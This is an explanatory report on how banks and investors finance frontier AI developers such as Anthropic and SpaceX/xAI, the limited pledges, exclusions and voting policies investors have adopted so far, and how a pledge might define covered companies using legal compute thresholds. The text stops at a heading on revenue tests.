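# Investor pledges to withhold capital from AI developers, and what they cover

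## How AI developers raise money, and what banks and investors do

A pledge to withhold capital is a public commitment by a bank, pension fund, asset manager or other financial institution not to provide some or all types of funding to specified companies. Institutions have made such pledges about coal mining, tobacco and some types of weapons. They can also make them about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These include Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and xAI, which Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX has owned since February 2026.

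How much a pledge stops depends on how money reaches the developer. A bank may lend the developer its own money, or it may sell the developer's new shares or bonds to other investors for a fee, often guaranteeing the sale. Bankers call this second activity underwriting. Newspapers tend to call both activities financing, but a loan can stay in a bank's accounts for years, while a share sale worth tens of billions of dollars can pass through them in two days and leave only the fee.

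Developers raise these sums mainly to pay for computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Its future commitments are much larger. At the end of June, it had signed $321 billion in leases that had not yet begun, most of them for computing capacity, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). By the same date, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus as quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

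### Venture rounds and convertible notes

In a venture round, a private company issues new shares and sells them directly to a fairly small number of investors, who supply all the money. A bank may advise or make introductions, but the sale doesn't require one. Anthropic closed a $65 billion round in May 2026 (Wealth Professional, *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*), and OpenAI had announced a $122 billion round by March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic's venture backers include Iconiq, Coatue and Spark.

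Convertible notes are loans that the lender may swap for shares. Anthropic's lenders through these notes are mostly the companies that sell it computing power. Amazon lent it $8.0 billion this way between 2023 and 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found in Amazon's quarterly report that these notes were converting into non-voting preferred shares. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic still owed Amazon $6.2 billion in notes and could borrow another $77 billion the same way from Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom.

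In its prospectus, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but very little of that was money spent. A change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares that noteholders could claim, and under accounting rules the company records that increase as a loss.

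Convertible notes are awkward to cover in a pledge because they are debt when the lender pays but may have become shares by the time anyone checks whether the pledge was kept.

### Bank loans and bonds

Banks usually lend to developers through a revolving credit facility, which lets the company borrow up to a set limit, repay and borrow again during a fixed term. Anthropic obtained a $2.5 billion facility in May 2025, enlarged it to about $3 billion, and in September 2026 replaced it with a five-year, $15 billion facility from a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley. One or two banks in such a group arrange the deal, but every member commits to lend a share of the money, so the arrangers of these loans also supply capital.

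No money moves at signing. Each bank must lend its share whenever Anthropic asks within the five years and meets the agreed conditions, and banks usually charge a small yearly fee on the undrawn amount. The undrawn commitment does not appear among the bank's assets, but capital rules require the bank to hold some of its own funds against it. Once Anthropic draws the money, the loan becomes an asset on each lender's balance sheet. It stays there, and the lender bears the risk that Anthropic cannot repay, until Anthropic repays or the lender sells its portion.

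The banks earn interest at a margin above a benchmark rate. The Business Times reports that the margin is 0.75 percentage points if Anthropic has an A credit rating and 1.25 points if it has a BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion at BBB-, the margin would earn the banks a total of $187.5 million a year. Anthropic also gave the lenders guarantees and claims on its assets, which end if two of the three main rating agencies rate it investment grade.

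A bond splits a loan into many small pieces that investors can trade. Insurance companies, pension funds and other large investors supply the money, and banks arrange the sale. A bond's credit rating matters because many of these buyers stick mainly to investment-grade debt. None of the three rating agencies had published a rating for Anthropic when it filed its prospectus in the autumn of 2026. Earlier, in June, SpaceX listed its shares, won investment-grade ratings and sold $25 billion of bonds.

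That bond sale also replaced bank lending. Before its share sale, SpaceX had taken a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to repay from its next sale of securities. In *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Inaugural Bond Issuance* (2026), the company said it planned to use the bond proceeds to repay the bridge loan in full and spend the rest on "general corporate purposes", the standard phrase for money that a company may use as it likes. The banks' exposure would therefore pass to bondholders. The bonds fell in price as soon as trading began, steeply enough to stun lenders, according to The Business Times, and the buyers bore that loss.

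### Data centres, chip leases and private credit

Much of the money that finances an AI developer never goes to the developer. For example, a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists to own an asset and borrow against it, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes the debt and repays its lenders from the rent. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece together one such arrangement, with about $35 billion of debt, from the filings of four companies other than Anthropic.

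Apollo and Blackstone, which are investment firms rather than banks, provided the money for that vehicle. They made the loans as private credit, using money from insurers, pension funds and other investors, who ultimately bear the risk. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, so the lenders relied on Broadcom's credit for most of the sum and on Anthropic's for much less of it.

A second vehicle, for $63 billion, involves both suppliers and arrangers. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the chips if the vehicle fails. Blackstone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which ranks behind it. Broadcom has agreed to absorb falls in the value of the equipment, up to the amount of the first-lien debt. It is unclear from the announcement how much of the first-lien debt the banks will keep and how much they will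 pass on to other lenders.

*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* briefly mentions a comparable arrangement, SpaceX's $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease AI chips and servers.

Data centres are financed in much the same way. Outlook Business reported that banks led by Morgan Stanley were discussing $15 billion of debt for a Texas data centre that Anthropic would use, including a $14 billion bridge loan. The builder, Nexus Data Centres, would borrow the money with Google's backing. Lending that relies on a single asset's income for repayment is called project finance. A pledge that names only Anthropic would not cover a loan to Nexus, or to a vehicle set up to finance chips, unless its wording also included such borrowers.

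### How the banks sold Anthropic's shares

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic set the terms of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public. The offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement. Anthropic sold 956,351,354 of the shares. Its seven co-founders sold the other 23,648,646 and kept the proceeds, nearly $2 billion. The primary market is the sale of new securities, in which the company gets the money, and the secondary market is trading in existing ones. This offering included both.

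A further $26 billion came from a private placement, a direct sale to chosen investors alongside the public offering. The buyers included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, and Nvidia was due to take $10 billion, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

In Anthropic's public offering, investment funds and individuals supplied the money, and 22 banks acted as intermediaries. In the weeks before pricing, the banks helped with the prospectus, presented the company to investors and collected orders at an indicative price of $70 to $78. The banks that lead this work and keep the list of orders are called bookrunners. By the weekend before pricing, investors had asked for nearly seven times the number of shares on offer. Throughout this period, the banks had made no commitment to Anthropic, and investors' orders were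 only indications of interest.

In a firm commitment, the usual form for a large offering, the banks promise at pricing to buy the whole issue from the company and resell it. If a bank promises only its best efforts to sell the shares, the company keeps any that do not sell. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its June offering, sets out the standard terms. The underwriting agreement bears the same date as the final prospectus. Each bank agrees to buy a stated number of shares and is responsible only for that number. If the banks take any of the shares, they must take and pay for all of them, subject to legal approvals and some other conditions.

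Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each committed to 20.5% of Anthropic's offering, or about 201 million shares ($16.7 billion), according to the final prospectus as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO to generate $550 million in fees for Wall Street banks*. JPMorgan and Citigroup each took 10%, and Bank of America took 3%.

Trading began on 19 November, and the sale was due to close on the 20th, when the banks would pay Anthropic and deliver the shares to the investors. So the banks bore the risk of the full $81.3 billion for two days, but they already had orders for several times that amount.

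The risk was small but real. If buyers for a tenth of Goldman's shares had withdrawn and the price had then dropped 10%, Goldman would have lost about $167 million, more than its whole fee.

The banks take that fee as a discount on the shares. *Wall Street banks set for banner year*, by Valle and Wang, reports from the final prospectus that the 22 banks together earned about $550 million, or 0.68% of the money raised. That is 56 cents a share, so the banks in effect bought at about $82.44 and sold at $83. Anthropic bore $536.7 million of the cost and the co-founders $13.3 million. Fees on smaller IPOs run as high as 7%. Valle and Wang explain that banks accept far less on giant IPOs for the prestige, their place in industry rankings and the chance of later business, including lending.

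For 30 days after pricing, the banks also had an option, called a greenshoe, to buy up to 147 million more shares from Anthropic at the offer price. Its main use is to steady the share price. The banks first sell investors more shares than they have agreed to buy from the company, so they must obtain the rest later. If the price rises, they use the option to get those shares, and the company receives more money (up to $12.2 billion in Anthropic's case). If the price falls, they buy the shares in the market instead, which helps hold the price up but raises nothing extra for the company. According to SpaceX's prospectus, such trading may keep the price above the level that an independent market would set.

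Once a bank has delivered its shares, the fee may be all that remains of the transaction on its balance sheet, but some ties last longer. An underwriter can face legal claims over a misleading prospectus, and SpaceX and its banks agreed to indemnify each other against certain such liabilities. SpaceX also promised not to issue more shares for 180 days without Goldman's consent, with some exceptions. Other parts of the same bank may also buy and hold the shares as investors, for the bank itself or for clients.

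After an IPO, changes in the share price mostly affect investors. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day and fell 8.5% on the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), but none of those trades brought the company any money. Index funds soon start buying in this secondary market too, because they hold every security on a published list in set proportions and must buy a large new company's shares once it joins the list.

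### The SpaceX offering

SpaceX had gone public five months earlier in what was then the largest IPO on record. It had acquired xAI with its own stock in February 2026, and it planned to spend part of the IPO proceeds on AI computing, Fortune (2026) reported. Anyone who bought the shares therefore had to invest in rockets, satellites and a frontier AI developer together.

The SpaceX fee figures below come from orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR*, which copies them from the cover of the final prospectus. The preliminary prospectus listed 23 underwriters. In its closing announcement, SpaceX (2026) named 22, ten of them as bookrunners.

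| | Anthropic, November 2026 | SpaceX, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the main offering | 980,000,000 | 555,555,555 |
| Price per share | $83 | $135 |
| Amount raised | $81.3 billion | $75.0 billion |
| Underwriters | 22 | 22 at closing |
| Total fee | about $550 million | $500 million |
| Fee per share | about $0.56 | $0.90 |
| Fee as a share of the amount raised | 0.68% | 0.67% |
| Fee to Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley | about $113 million each | about $100 million each |
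| Extra shares under option | 147,000,000 | 83,333,333 |
| Fee on the extra shares | none | none |

The last row is unusual because banks normally earn their fee on the extra shares as well. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Strikes Rare Deal to Pay $0 to Bankers for IPO Greenshoe* (2026) put the lost fees for SpaceX's banks at $75 million. At Anthropic's rate, the same concession was worth up to about $82 million. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Khaleej Times that most companies could not demand such terms. Anthropic did not tell some of its banks what they would be paid until the night of pricing, and they still stayed in the deal. The developers knew that banks were competing hard for these mandates.

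### Banks that lent first and sold shares later

Seven banks stood behind the $2.5 billion facility that Anthropic obtained in May 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments* (2025) lists them as Morgan Stanley, Barclays, Citibank, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Royal Bank of Canada and Mitsubishi UFJ. (The article describes them as having "underwritten" the loan. In that use the word means only that they committed to provide the money, so a pledge that speaks of underwriting ought to add "of securities".)

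Four of those lenders, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Citi, later made the largest disclosed commitments in the IPO. Together they underwrote 61% of it, or nearly $50 billion. Bank of America, which underwrote 3%, was not among the 2025 lenders, but it was helping to arrange the $63 billion chip vehicle by the time the shares went on sale.

According to SpaceX's filing, all ten of its bookrunners had affiliates that were lenders or agents on the bridge loan, and nine also had affiliates lending under its credit facility. The filing names no lender among the thirteen lower-ranking underwriters. It refers to affiliates because the company that sells the shares and the company that makes the loan are usually separate legal entities within one banking group, which matters when drafting a pledge.

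Big banks both lend to most big clients and underwrite their offerings, so the overlap does not prove that the loans won the mandates. The bankers seem to have thought the loans helped, though. Pau notes in *Anthropic in Talks to Add Billions to Bank Credit Line* that companies often enlarge their credit lines before an IPO and that many of the lending banks also work on the offering. Outlook Business reported that several banks hoping for a role in Anthropic's share sale were interested in the planned expansion of its credit facility, and the enlarged facility was signed two months before the sale. If lending does help banks win underwriting work, a bank that stopped lending to a developer would also risk losing its share of the underwriting fees, even if its pledge allowed it to earn them.

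## What investors have promised about AI developers so far

As of early December 2026, no bank appears to have promised to withhold loans or underwriting from a frontier developer. The only refusals are about owning shares, and they come from pension funds and one asset manager. The reported reasons are price, control and military work, not the dangers of advanced AI. Other investors have taken weaker steps. One public official asked Anthropic to delay its share sale, several pension funds have reserved the right to vote against directors who neglect AI risks, and a larger group has published what it expects of companies that make or use AI.

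### AkademikerPension and SpaceX

AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund with about $25 billion, put SpaceX on its exclusion list on 29 May 2026, two weeks before the company's IPO. SpaceX owns xAI, which trains frontier models, so this is the clearest case so far of an investor refusing capital to a frontier AI developer. The fund's chief investment officer, Anders Schelde, explained the decision in an email to Schwartzkopff, who reported it for Bloomberg.

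Schelde called SpaceX "grossly overvalued". The company wanted a valuation of at least $1.8 trillion, but AkademikerPension calculated that it could not reasonably be worth more than $1 trillion.

Schelde also objected to Elon Musk's control of the company. AkademikerPension expected Musk to hold about 80% of the votes while serving as chief executive, chief technology officer and chair of the board. In a statement quoted in CNA's *Danish pension fund excludes SpaceX citing governance and valuation*, the fund said this concentration of power "makes it impossible to remove Musk against his will". Schelde said the fund would have excluded SpaceX for this even at a reasonable price, so a lower share price alone would not end the exclusion.

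Schelde did not object to SpaceX's AI work. He said AkademikerPension would "like to be able to invest in SpaceX and its technologies" if the price and governance were different. He also expected that once OpenAI lists its shares and the main indices include them, they will "most likely enter our passive equity portfolio", which follows an index. The fund's own stock-pickers may also buy them, depending on the price and a risk assessment. The SpaceX decision is therefore not a precedent for refusing to invest in AI developers in general.

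The decision is still a useful model of scope. Schelde said the fund would "not participate in the IPO, or any secondary-market transaction involving the company", and that this included the indexed part of its share portfolio, which many exclusions don't cover. Schelde's statement does not cover new bonds, which are neither part of an IPO nor a secondary-market transaction, and SpaceX sold bonds that same month. The exclusion list may well bar those too, but a drafter would do better to name them.

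AkademikerPension has made this kind of decision before. It sold its Tesla shares in 2025, saying Musk was "in the process of destroying" the brand, and in January 2026 it said it was selling its US government bonds because the United States was "not a good credit".

### The other Danish funds

Several Danish pension companies declined to invest in SpaceX in the days before its listing. Velliv excluded it on 12 June, the day trading began. B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026) quotes Velliv's head of sustainable investment, Ulla Bendiktson, who criticised the valuation, the way the shares were coming to market and the very limited influence shareholders would have. B.T. also lists PFA, Danica and Pædagogernes Pension among the funds that had declined to invest. It does not report whether PFA and Danica excluded the company or only passed on the offering,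 which would leave them free to buy the shares later.

Two others did not join them. Sampension leaves its listed American shares to outside managers and had not decided to exclude SpaceX. PensionDanmark declined to discuss individual companies.

Pædagogernes Pension, which manages more than 100 billion kroner (roughly $15 billion) for 130,000 members, most of them childcare workers, objected for a different reason. It does not invest in weapons, and it classed SpaceX as a weapons stock because the company's Starshield division has secret contracts with the US military and intelligence agencies, according to *Danske pensionskasser boykooter SpaceX på grund af våbenforbindelser og ledelsesrisici*, published by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The contracts cover spy satellites and finding targets for missiles. HeadTopics attributes the same view to AkademikerPension, but that seems inconsistent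 with Schelde's wish to invest in SpaceX's technologies.

Norway's oil fund, the world's largest single investor, chose instead to hold SpaceX shares. By August 2026 its stake was worth nearly 8 billion Danish kroner (about $1.2 billion), or 0.05% of the company, according to *Norges oliefond ejer SpaceX-aktier for 8 mia. kr* (Lindahl-Jessen, 2026). That amount equals a twentieth of everything AkademikerPension manages.

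### Exclusions over military use

The best-known exclusion of an AI company over the use of its products came before these listings. In October 2024 the Norwegian firm Storebrand Asset Management dropped Palantir, an American data-analysis company that sells to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies but is not a frontier developer. Storebrand cited Palantir's "sales of products and services to Israel for use in occupied Palestinian territories", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Norwegian Investor Dumps Palantir Over AI Surveillance*. It believed these included "AI-based predictive policing systems", which are meant to identify people likely to commit attacks, and it feared a breach of international humanitarian law.

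Storebrand could also point to official advice. Norway's government had warned businesses that March about economic activity in the Israeli settlements, ThePrint reports.

Globes' *Norwegian firm disinvests from Palantir over Israel ties* put the holding at $24 million, a small stake in a company then worth $96 billion. Palantir's shares rose nearly 3% on the Friday after the news.

A fund that excludes companies over how armed forces use their products could apply the same rule to frontier AI developers. OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the US military in June 2025. In 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to seize Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Both cases appear in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*. No fund seems to have excluded either company on this ground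 yet.

### Where the banks stand

Banks have shown little sign of reluctance to finance AI developers. In September 2026, insiders at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity. Banks signed Anthropic's enlarged credit facility that month and underwrote its IPO two months later.

According to Place (2026), in *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it*, the approach at banks was still "full steam ahead" after that month of warnings. The article is about the AI that banks use to cut their own costs, so it is only indirect evidence of how they feel about financing developers, and the loans and share sales are better evidence.

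Analysts gave similar answers when Axios asked them about the warnings for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026). Naveen Sarma of the rating agency S&P said "No" when asked whether an AI apocalypse was a concern, and added that whether a company might end civilisation doesn't come up in meetings. That matters for lending because the interest on Anthropic's credit facility depends on its credit rating. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. Axios noted that the danger may even help sales if companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves against it.

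Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was more worried about an operational or security failure. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after a faulty software update. An investor can avoid that kind of loss by holding a different company's shares, but selling a developer's shares does not protect a pension fund from a catastrophe that would hit everyone. A pledge based on catastrophic risk therefore needs some reason beyond protecting the fund's own returns from that one company.

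Some large investors have promised to stay invested in AI developers. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’* that GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds and intends to remain invested "through the IPO and beyond". Swedbank bought shares in the offering for seven actively managed pension funds, and the shares will make up about 0.3% of the funds' equity investments. Its portfolio manager Pertti Rahnel had wanted more shares, according to Portfolio.hu's *Merész húzás az aktívan kezelt nyugdíjalapoktól* (2026).

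Investors with ethical mandates are divided. Ellmen (2026) writes in *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* that the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together paid $7.5 million for 250,000 Anthropic shares in 2024 because they thought the company's mission fitted their own. Ellmen found that by October 2026 the responsible-investment industry was debating whether it should own AI companies at all.

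### New York City's request to Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, about five weeks before Anthropic priced its shares, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked for a delay. The comptroller oversees pension funds that provide benefits to more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August.

Levine wanted Anthropic to address concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development before it went public. "Instead of proceeding headlong with its IPO," Levine wrote, Anthropic should concentrate on "addressing these unprecedented risks" (CNA, *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*). Amodei had already called for an industry-wide slowdown. According to Daily Sabah, Levine argued that the same prudence about the pace of AI should extend to "the timing of an IPO", and that investors also had to assess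 the safety questions.

This statement is based more directly on AI safety than any other investor statement directed at a frontier developer, but it withheld no money. The city's funds had only about $7 million in Anthropic, around 0.002% of their assets, held through private equity funds. Neither report mentions a threat to sell that stake or to stay out of the offering. A spokesperson for the comptroller expected the funds to "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares that the city tracks. AkademikerPension, by contrast, had blocked SpaceX from entering its portfolio through an index.

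Anthropic went ahead with the offering in November.

Levine had also written to Musk in May, with Marcie Frost, chief executive of the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), and New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli. They raised "serious concerns" about SpaceX's "extreme governance structure". AkademikerPension said the American funds' worries were similar to its own, but it had ruled out buying the shares, while the Americans had complained by letter.

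### Pension money already invested

The city's $7 million was invested indirectly, through a fund, which is easy to overlook. A pension fund commits money to a venture capital or private equity fund and becomes one of its limited partners. The firm that runs the fund, called the general partner, chooses the companies and usually puts in less than 5% of the money itself. A pension fund can therefore end up owning part of Anthropic without having decided to.

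The research group Empower worked with the Business and Human Rights Centre, Open MIC and Heartland Initiative to identify 32 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose generative AI was being developed, marketed or positioned for present or future military use. At least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, had money in those companies.

In this study, the Business and Human Rights Centre uses "high-risk" to refer to military applications of the technology. Its figure therefore does not measure how many funds are exposed to developers whose models might cause a catastrophe, although the three frontier developers named would fall into both groups. The figure also counts a stake of a few thousand dollars the same as one of a few hundred million. The study does show that indirect ownership is common, so a pledge that covers only the shares a fund buys itself would leave much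 of this exposure in place.

The researchers want pension funds to write their limits into contracts with general partners. A pension fund could, for example, require reports on military uses or rule out certain investments in a side letter, which is a separate agreement between one investor and a fund's manager. Some pension managers worry that a general partner would turn them away, or that setting such terms oversteps a limited partner's role. The researchers answer that limited partners already routinely negotiate fees and exclusion lists, and that a general partner's refusal of basic safeguards is a warning sign. The second point is weaker when a venture fund has more willing investors than it needs. The researchers partly recognise this, since they urge pension funds to make the same demands together.

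### Promises to vote against directors

Shareholders in listed companies can vote on who sits on the board. Three American public pension funds have changed their voting policies to cover AI: San Francisco's ($33 billion), Vermont's ($7 billion) and Florida's ($257 billion). The opening summary of Responsible Investor's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings* describes this as a pledge to oppose directors at companies that lack AI oversight. The policies are looser than that, as are those of CalPERS, which added its AI language in April 2026, and Railpen, which runs the British railway workers' pensions.

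| Fund | What the fund must find | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Poor AI oversight or management caused material harm to shareholders | "May" vote against the directors responsible |
| Vermont | Poor AI oversight or management materially affected shareholders | "May" review the directors' election case by case |
| Florida | The board failed to set risk guidelines, review management's proposals and establish expertise | "May" oppose the directors responsible |
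| CalPERS | AI oversight failed or was insufficient | "May" withhold votes from nominees |
| Railpen | "Egregious social impact" and inadequate governance | "Will consider" a vote against the director responsible |

The San Francisco, Vermont and Railpen wording comes from *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a survey by the American shareholder advocacy group Majority Action. Pension Policy International's *US pension funds to target directors over AI oversight failings* quotes Florida's wording, and *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) quotes CalPERS's.

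None of the five funds has promised to vote against anyone, and they differ in what would allow them to do so. If a frontier developer's model injured members of the public and the share price held up, San Francisco and Vermont would have no ground to act under these clauses. San Francisco adds that, without a material incident, it will generally not base votes on a company's AI oversight. Florida and CalPERS can act on a failure of oversight before anybody is hurt. Only Railpen names harm to society as a trigger, but it must also find bad governance.

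Such policies are still rare. Majority Action reported in February 2026 that none of the 25 largest American public pension funds mentioned AI in its voting policy. Florida's fund is big enough to be in that group, so the survey either missed its policy or came before it. Lindsey Stewart of the research firm Morningstar Sustainalytics told Responsible Investor that many institutions were making their policies less detailed to keep their freedom to decide. Stewart did not expect AI clauses on director elections to become widespread.

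Only shareholders can vote, so a fund that refuses a company's shares also gives up its say over the board. At SpaceX it gives up little, because Musk can outvote all the other shareholders combined. Members of the public have owned Anthropic shares only since 19 November 2026, and the policies have not yet been tested there.

Shareholders can also vote on proposals from other shareholders. Most of those about AI are requests for information on how boards oversee it, what harm it might do to society and how the company manages the risks. No such proposal had won a majority when Pension Policy International covered the three funds. The closest were at Netflix, with 43.3%, and Apple, with 37.5%. Average support was 30% for the 15 AI resolutions in a 2025 Morningstar Sustainalytics study, compared with 16% for 400 resolutions on other social and environmental subjects.

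Support varied widely among asset managers. On the AI resolutions the study classed as significant, European managers voted in favour 84% of the time and American ones 41%. MFS, Fidelity and Principal backed more than 70% of the AI resolutions they voted on, and State Street and Vanguard backed none. Managers who voted no often said the disclosures would burden the company or reveal commercial secrets.

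### Expectations and beliefs

In the weakest commitments, investors state what they expect of companies but attach no consequence. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, and the British manager Legal & General have both published detailed expectations on AI. They want boards to answer for AI risks, companies to be able to explain how their systems were trained and tested, and outside experts to audit the systems. Norges Bank published its expectations in 2023, but the fund still invested in SpaceX.

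Much of investors' contact with companies about AI also concerns businesses other than frontier developers. In 2025 the California State Teachers' Retirement System met executives of 18 companies to ask about AI's effect on jobs in sectors such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. The asset manager Federated Hermes concentrates on small and medium-sized software firms, partly because their managers are easier to reach. DiNapoli, as trustee of New York State's $273 billion pension fund, has pressed Amazon, Salesforce, Meta and Pinterest to say more about layoffs they attributed to AI.

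In October 2026 a coalition of investors managing more than $11 trillion published joint expectations on AI governance. It asked companies for published principles, board oversight, evidence that they apply the principles, and impact assessments. The coalition is probably the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, which has asked technology companies for the same four things since 2024. It had 64 investor members managing $11.3 trillion in November 2025, according to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap*. That total covers everything the members manage, and they have not offered to withhold any of it.

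Caldecott (2026), who works on sustainable finance at Oxford, pointed out in *What do investors believe about AI?* that the coalition took no position on the questions that divide investors. Caldecott also found that few investors had worked out their beliefs about AI and fewer had written them down. Seven companies heavily involved in AI, including SpaceX, make up about a fifth of the MSCI World, a leading index of global shares.

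Caldecott's project, Silicon Boundaries, has fifteen questions for investors, each with two possible answers. Five concern the most capable models, including whether developers should slow down and whether they should submit to independent audits. Others cover military work and the concentration of power in a few companies. The project describes seven types of investor based on their likely answers. One type is most concerned about catastrophe, another about moving too slowly, and a third about investors losing their money.

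Written beliefs do not commit an investor to sell, but Caldecott notes that they can rule a company out. They would also state the reason for any later pledge, which would help outsiders judge whether a fund was applying the pledge consistently. AkademikerPension's reasons, for example, explain why it can refuse to invest in SpaceX and still accept OpenAI.

*The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is based on a larger consultation, which consisted of 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. The discussions covered what real-world outcomes investors could aim for, which actions they could take, and what support they would need.

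Most participants worked in stewardship teams for listed shares, which talk to companies and decide how to vote. These teams know the tools in the last two groups of commitments well, but they do not usually approve loans or run share offerings. When the report appeared in April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all still private, so a team that dealt only with listed shares had no vote at any of them.

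## Defining which companies a pledge covers

AkademikerPension excluded SpaceX by name, but an institution that wants to withhold capital from frontier developers in general needs a rule for deciding which companies those are. Anthropic is an easy case because it does little besides train and sell AI models. Alphabet, Google's parent, is harder to classify because it trains some of the most capable models but earns most of its money from advertising. SpaceX is also harder to classify because it launches rockets as well as training models.

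### Lists of names

A list is the easiest definition to apply, because a loan officer can check in a minute whether a company is on it. But lists go out of date. If a bank had listed xAI in 2025, the entry would have been of little use by June 2026, when the shares on sale were in xAI's new owner, SpaceX.

New York and the European Union will maintain lists that an institution could adopt. New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which must publish the names of those that have filed. A developer that never files would be missing from the list and would face a penalty of only $1,000 a day plus its share of the cost of running the scheme.

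According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with "systemic risk". The list names models, so a bank would have to work out which company made each one and whose shares or debt to avoid.

### Computing thresholds

Both lists depend on legal definitions, which a drafter can also copy into a pledge. The American wording below comes from California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's amended act uses almost identical terms. The European wording comes from the European Commission's *Article 51*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* and the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

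| | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Foundation model: "trained on a broad data set", general in its output and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | General-purpose AI model: "displays significant generality" and competently performs many distinct tasks |
| Threshold | Frontier model: a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" | Model with systemic risk: has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 floating-point operations |
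| Company | Frontier developer: a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power | Provider: a body that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge" |
| Size of company | Large frontier developer: a frontier developer that, counting its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues" above $500 million the calendar year before | No revenue test |

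The American count of computing includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training, so a pledge with this wording would apply before the model is finished. The company must also use that much computing itself, so a hospital that makes small adjustments to someone else's frontier model does not seem to count. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model may become a provider itself if the work takes more than a third of the computing used for the original, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

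Training a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Anthropic spent more than 60 times that amount on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Much of the money went on serving customers, but Anthropic is still very unlikely to fall below the threshold. New York's original bill also had a cost test, and covered only models whose training computing cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

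Outsiders have to rely on estimates like this because developers do not have to publish the real figure. California requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but the report does not have to include the amount of computing.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. California's thresholds at first covered only three models, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. But as chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and as training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The European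 Commission's *Recital 111* also calls for adjusting the EU threshold over time and adding benchmarks of what models can do.

A bank could define the companies its pledge covers by referring to the California definition "as amended", which would save it the work of revising the pledge. But lawmakers would then control which companies are covered. If California raised its threshold to reduce the industry's paperwork, the pledge would immediately cover fewer companies. The bank would keep control if it instead wrote the current threshold into the pledge and reviewed it every year.

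### Revenue, and what coal pledges did about conglomerates

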